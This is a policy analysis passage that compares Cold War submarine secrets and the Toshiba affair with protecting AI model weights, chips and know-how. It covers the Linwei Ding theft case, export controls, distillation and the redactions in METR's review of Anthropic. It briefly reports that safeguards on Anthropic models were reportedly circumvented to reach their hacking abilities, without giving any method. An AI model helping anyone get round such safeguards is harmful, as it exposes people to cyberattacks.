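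The US Navy's library of submarine sounds may already contain the most direct evidence. Analysts could compare recordings of one Victor III, at the same speed, before and after it received a new propeller. If only the blade-rate tonals and cavitation had weakened, the quieting would have come from the propeller. If the tonals from the pumps and generators had weakened too, the yard must have done other work on the submarine at the same time.

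## 2024 to 2026: how far the case applies to secrets in AI

The United States is now trying to protect a lead over China in artificial intelligence, and several writers have looked to the Toshiba affair for guidance. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of American controls on exports to China, opens with the sale of the milling machines. It argues from CoCom's record that lists of restricted goods keep growing, that a determined buyer gets around them, and that enforcing them causes disputes among allies. James Lewis, a think-tank analyst, is harsher in CEPA's *H200 a Perspective on Export Control Failures*. He writes that the United States reacted to the sale by tightening its own controls on machine tools, which drove American toolmakers out of business and left the country dependent on foreign suppliers, including China.

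Both works assume that the machines made Soviet submarines quieter, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* adds that NATO's sensors could then no longer track the boats. But the first quiet Soviet submarines went to sea too early for the machines to have made them quiet. The arguments about trade still hold despite this mistake, because they are based on how governments and companies behaved.

The forum post *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* deals with spying, but its example is the atomic bomb. This report's comparison between an AI company's know-how and a shipyard's skill appears to be new, and it deserves more suspicion than the older ones. The table compares the two cases.

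| What leaks | Submarines | AI | What the receiver still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something copyable | Key lists | Model weights | Chips to run the model |
| Equipment | Milling machines | AI chips and the tools that make them | Software and trained staff |
| Skill | Rafting, gear cutting, inspection | Training methods, chip manufacture | Practice, or people who have had it |

### A model is a file

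A developer trains an AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model gives good answers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, calls a finished model just "a large file on a computer" and warns that enormous investments count for nothing if a rival can steal it.

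The file is large only by everyday standards. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. (Nobody needs to steal this one, because Moonshot gives the weights away.)

John Walker's key lists are the closest match in the submarine story, because a buyer with the right machine could use a copy at once. Nothing that made an American submarine quiet could be copied and used so quickly. As Robert Morse told Congress in 1965, the hard part was putting the technology into practice.

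Unlike a stolen submarine, a stolen model might also help its new owner do research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

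The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. It is also weak evidence about messier work without clear answers. But if it is even roughly right, a thief who took the newest model would get both a product and part of the means of making the next one.

However, model weights go out of date quickly. The features that made Thresher quiet in 1961 were still worth having when the Victor III appeared 17 years later. Parekh (2026), in the commentator's newsletter *AI*, puts the American lead over China in AI at nine months. A Chinese company that stole the best American model would catch up at once, but unless it could train successors itself, it would start falling behind again when the owner finished a better one. One theft would therefore be worth much less than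 a steady supply, as with Walker's keys.

### What a company can lock up

A company defending its model weights has one advantage, since it can keep them in a few places and watch those places. The research organisation RAND started from this in its 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. A later RAND report extends the same framework to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind progress in AI. The framework defines five levels of security, matched to five grades of attacker.

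RAND considers insights far harder to contain than weights, because they are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The know-how behind American quieting was scattered too, but that helped to protect it, since no single spy could carry much of it away. A Soviet designer who learned about rafts also still faced years of engineering. An AI insight may be less safe, because some are short enough to explain in a conversation, and the person who hears one may already have the staff and computers to try it that week.

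The American government has also tried to control weights by law. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how, in January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers don't publish the weights) under export control for the first time. The rule covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and put no similar framework in its place. Such a rule can stop a company from placing its weights in a foreign data centre, but it wouldn't stop a thief.

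### Linwei Ding

The best documented theft of AI secrets involved Google's computing hardware and software, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

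Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and then founded his own. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach an international level in computing power. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

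In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jurors took three hours to reach a verdict. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand. He found too little evidence that Ding intended his conduct to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

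On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding has appealed (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). By contrast, Jerry Whitworth, Walker's main source, was sentenced to 365 years.

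In October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm that invests in start-ups and runs a programme for their founders. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). As with Toshiba in 1988, Washington restricted access to American money and markets to punish companies that its criminal courts had not tried.

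Nobody has shown that the theft helped China. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anybody. What he took was closer to a shipyard's knowledge than to a key list. Two thousand pages on how to link thousands of chips are useful to a team that has the chips and the engineers, but Ding's company was just starting out.

Treating Ding as typical would still be a mistake. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and companies are most likely to catch feeble thieves. A list of American spy cases drawn up in 1984 would have left out the Walker ring, which had been running since 1967 but had not yet been discovered. Court records therefore give only a minimum for how much has leaked, and the true amount may be much higher.

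### Chips and the machines that make them

The equivalent of Toshiba's milling machines is the hardware behind AI. Training and running a large model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. Making them takes some of the world's most precise machine tools, which come mainly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, reversing almost 30 years of trade policy, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the think tank CSIS. Nvidia kept selling Chinese customers chips that stayed within the limits. In October 2023 Washington tightened the rules by requiring licences for exports to 43 more countries through which chips might be reaching Chinese firms. In December 2024 it added restrictions on 24 kinds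 of chipmaking equipment and on the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. By August it had allowed sales again, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on minerals.

Chinese companies got American technology anyway. Parekh names three sources: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rented in data centres just outside the country, and answers from American models.

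Smuggling is less able to close the gap in AI than it was for the Leningrad shipyards. A navy needs only a few hundred propellers, so eight machines could make a real difference, but AI developers can use almost any quantity of chips. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated how much smuggled memory could help Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. It expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, and will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply on top of that supply, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but still produce only a ninth of the computing.

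Estimates of the gap in chips vary. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* asserts that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's, which implies a gap of more than 200 times. The two figures may cover different years and count different chips, but both show a large gap. The Council, which argues for keeping the controls, warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

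Satellite images and public records also show the gap. Cottier and Bye (2026) used them in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* to measure Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity as equal to 81,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. That would put Colossus 2 at nearly 1.2 million. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, about 12 per cent of what Colossus 2 has now.

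One data centre is a poor guide to China's total, however, because much of the computing that Chinese companies use is elsewhere. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign data centres at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about 12 times Horinger's capacity, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

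The Toshiba case involved nothing like this. The Soviet yards needed the machines in Leningrad, so they had to be shipped, and an inspector could have opened the crates on the pier in Yokohama. A Chinese company that rents chips in another country imports only the results. But a government with power over the data centre can have the company cut off in an afternoon, whereas Toshiba's machines went on working whatever Tokyo decided in 1987. Parekh writes that in November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies moved against all three sources at once.

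### Skill, and who can absorb it

A stolen or smuggled advantage lasts only if the receiver can build on it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet failure more to an inability to do this than to CoCom. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had about a thousand KGB officers collecting foreign technology, and it acquired a great deal, but its factories were bad at learning from it. For example, the managers of one chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve because it didn't say to use both hands or how many turns to make.

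Theft did matter in some industries, however. The Pentagon calculated from a KGB defector's documents that Soviet collection had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The Pentagon was campaigning for tighter controls, so its estimate of the effect may be somewhat high.

The article argues that China is a much more capable receiver of foreign technology, with companies that absorb it and then improve on it. Huawei, which the first Trump administration tried to cut off from American chips, is the standard example. The evidence on AI hardware gives this argument less support. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get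 them. Making software reliable takes years of complaints and corrections from users, much like quieting a submarine.

AI has its own version of shipyard skill, but most of it is in chip factories and in the software closest to the chips. The models themselves are far easier to transfer. The submarine case therefore suggests that the American lead in chips will last longer than the lead in models. The gaps in late 2026 fit that expectation, with the lead in chips measured as a multiple of 25 or more and the lead in models measured in months.

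### What rivals learn without stealing anything

In the late 1940s, people disagreed about which atomic secrets would most help a competitor. According to the historian Michael Gordin, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, worried about the most advanced technical details. His opponents thought that even a general outline saved a rival a lot of time by showing which paths were worth following.

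AI developers constantly show everyone what is now possible by releasing models, and their competitors can then invest in matching those models. The Soviet Navy had no such easy way to find out how quiet Thresher was.

Distillation provides more than an outline. A developer sends a large number of questions to a rival's model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. Rivals can collect a model's answers once it is on sale, much as the Soviets could record the sound of an American submarine at sea. But the Soviets could learn only how loud the submarine was from a recording, while training on a good model's answers transfers some of its ability.

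It is hard to say how much ability is involved. Parekh's newsletter shows the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months as Washington and the companies close off chips, rentals and distillation. But the closures came only that month, too recently to have slowed any Chinese model much. If the lead has grown, METR's findings make faster progress in the United States at least as good an explanation.

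A lead in months is also a cruder measure than decibels were for submarines, because everyone could at least agree on what a submarine was meant to do. An AI rival can be close behind on average and still fail at the hardest tasks. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared Kimi K3 with the best closed American models at breaking into computer systems, and Woodward and Rogoyski give the results. On a simulated company network with 32 steps to complete, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. In a set of 41 tasks that required attacking a web browser's software, the most capable American models took full control in about 20 and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so customers would not have seen the same performance.

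People also carry knowledge, so a country that keeps its secrets may still lose its lead if it fails to attract or keep researchers. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that experts who move to whichever country offers the best pay and computers can make export controls largely ineffective over time. An American submarine designer in the 1960s could not have taken a better-paid job in Leningrad, but moving abroad or to a competitor is an ordinary career step for AI researchers. The United States used to gain from this movement, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford University figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

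### The price of secrecy

METR's study of Anthropic shows how secrecy limits what outsiders can learn. Anthropic let METR's team see a great deal, on condition that the company could remove confidential material from the published version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. It said the aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

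The reason is believable, and it suggests that Anthropic regards knowledge of how its research is going as valuable apart from the weights. A company could also give the same reason for hiding almost anything. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely state its main conclusions about risk. But a reader who doubts those conclusions can't check them against most of the evidence for them.

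In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside reviewer, accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR could hardly have raised this point without access to private data. The US Navy had a milder form of this access problem when it kept SOSUS data from its own crews.

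Secrecy can also slow the work it protects. American submarines became quiet because the people who listened to them and the people who designed them could compare results. If an AI laboratory lets each researcher see only a small part of a project, a spy can learn less, but colleagues are also less likely to spot mistakes. If the lead comes from constant small improvements, as it did in quieting, strict limits on access could hold back progress more than a leak would.

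Restrictions on AI can also hurt allies. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Reports suggested that someone had found a way around the safeguards, giving access to the models' hacking abilities. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including, at first, the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody.

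A second letter on 26 June exempted the foreign employees and some trusted partners from the restrictions on the more specialised model, and the more widely used model was available abroad again from 1 July. Businesses in allied countries had lost their tools mid-task. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might turn off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the power to deny it in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. They expect the same response to controls on AI. Norwegian and Japanese officials in 1987 would have recognised the problem, although Toshiba and Kongsberg had broken export rules, while the companies that lost access in June 2026 had done nothing wrong.

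Lewis objects that controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. He cites Turkey, which began making its own drones after Washington refused to sell it American ones, and American software firms, which were losing ground abroad until the government lifted its limits on encryption in 1999. He expects chip controls to leave China with a stronger chip industry. Epoch AI's figures don't contradict him, because they end around 2030 and he is thinking in decades. CoCom could also think in decades, since a submarine stayed in service for that long. Whether a few years' delay is worth a stronger rival afterwards depends on how much AI changes in those years, and the submarine case is no guide to that.
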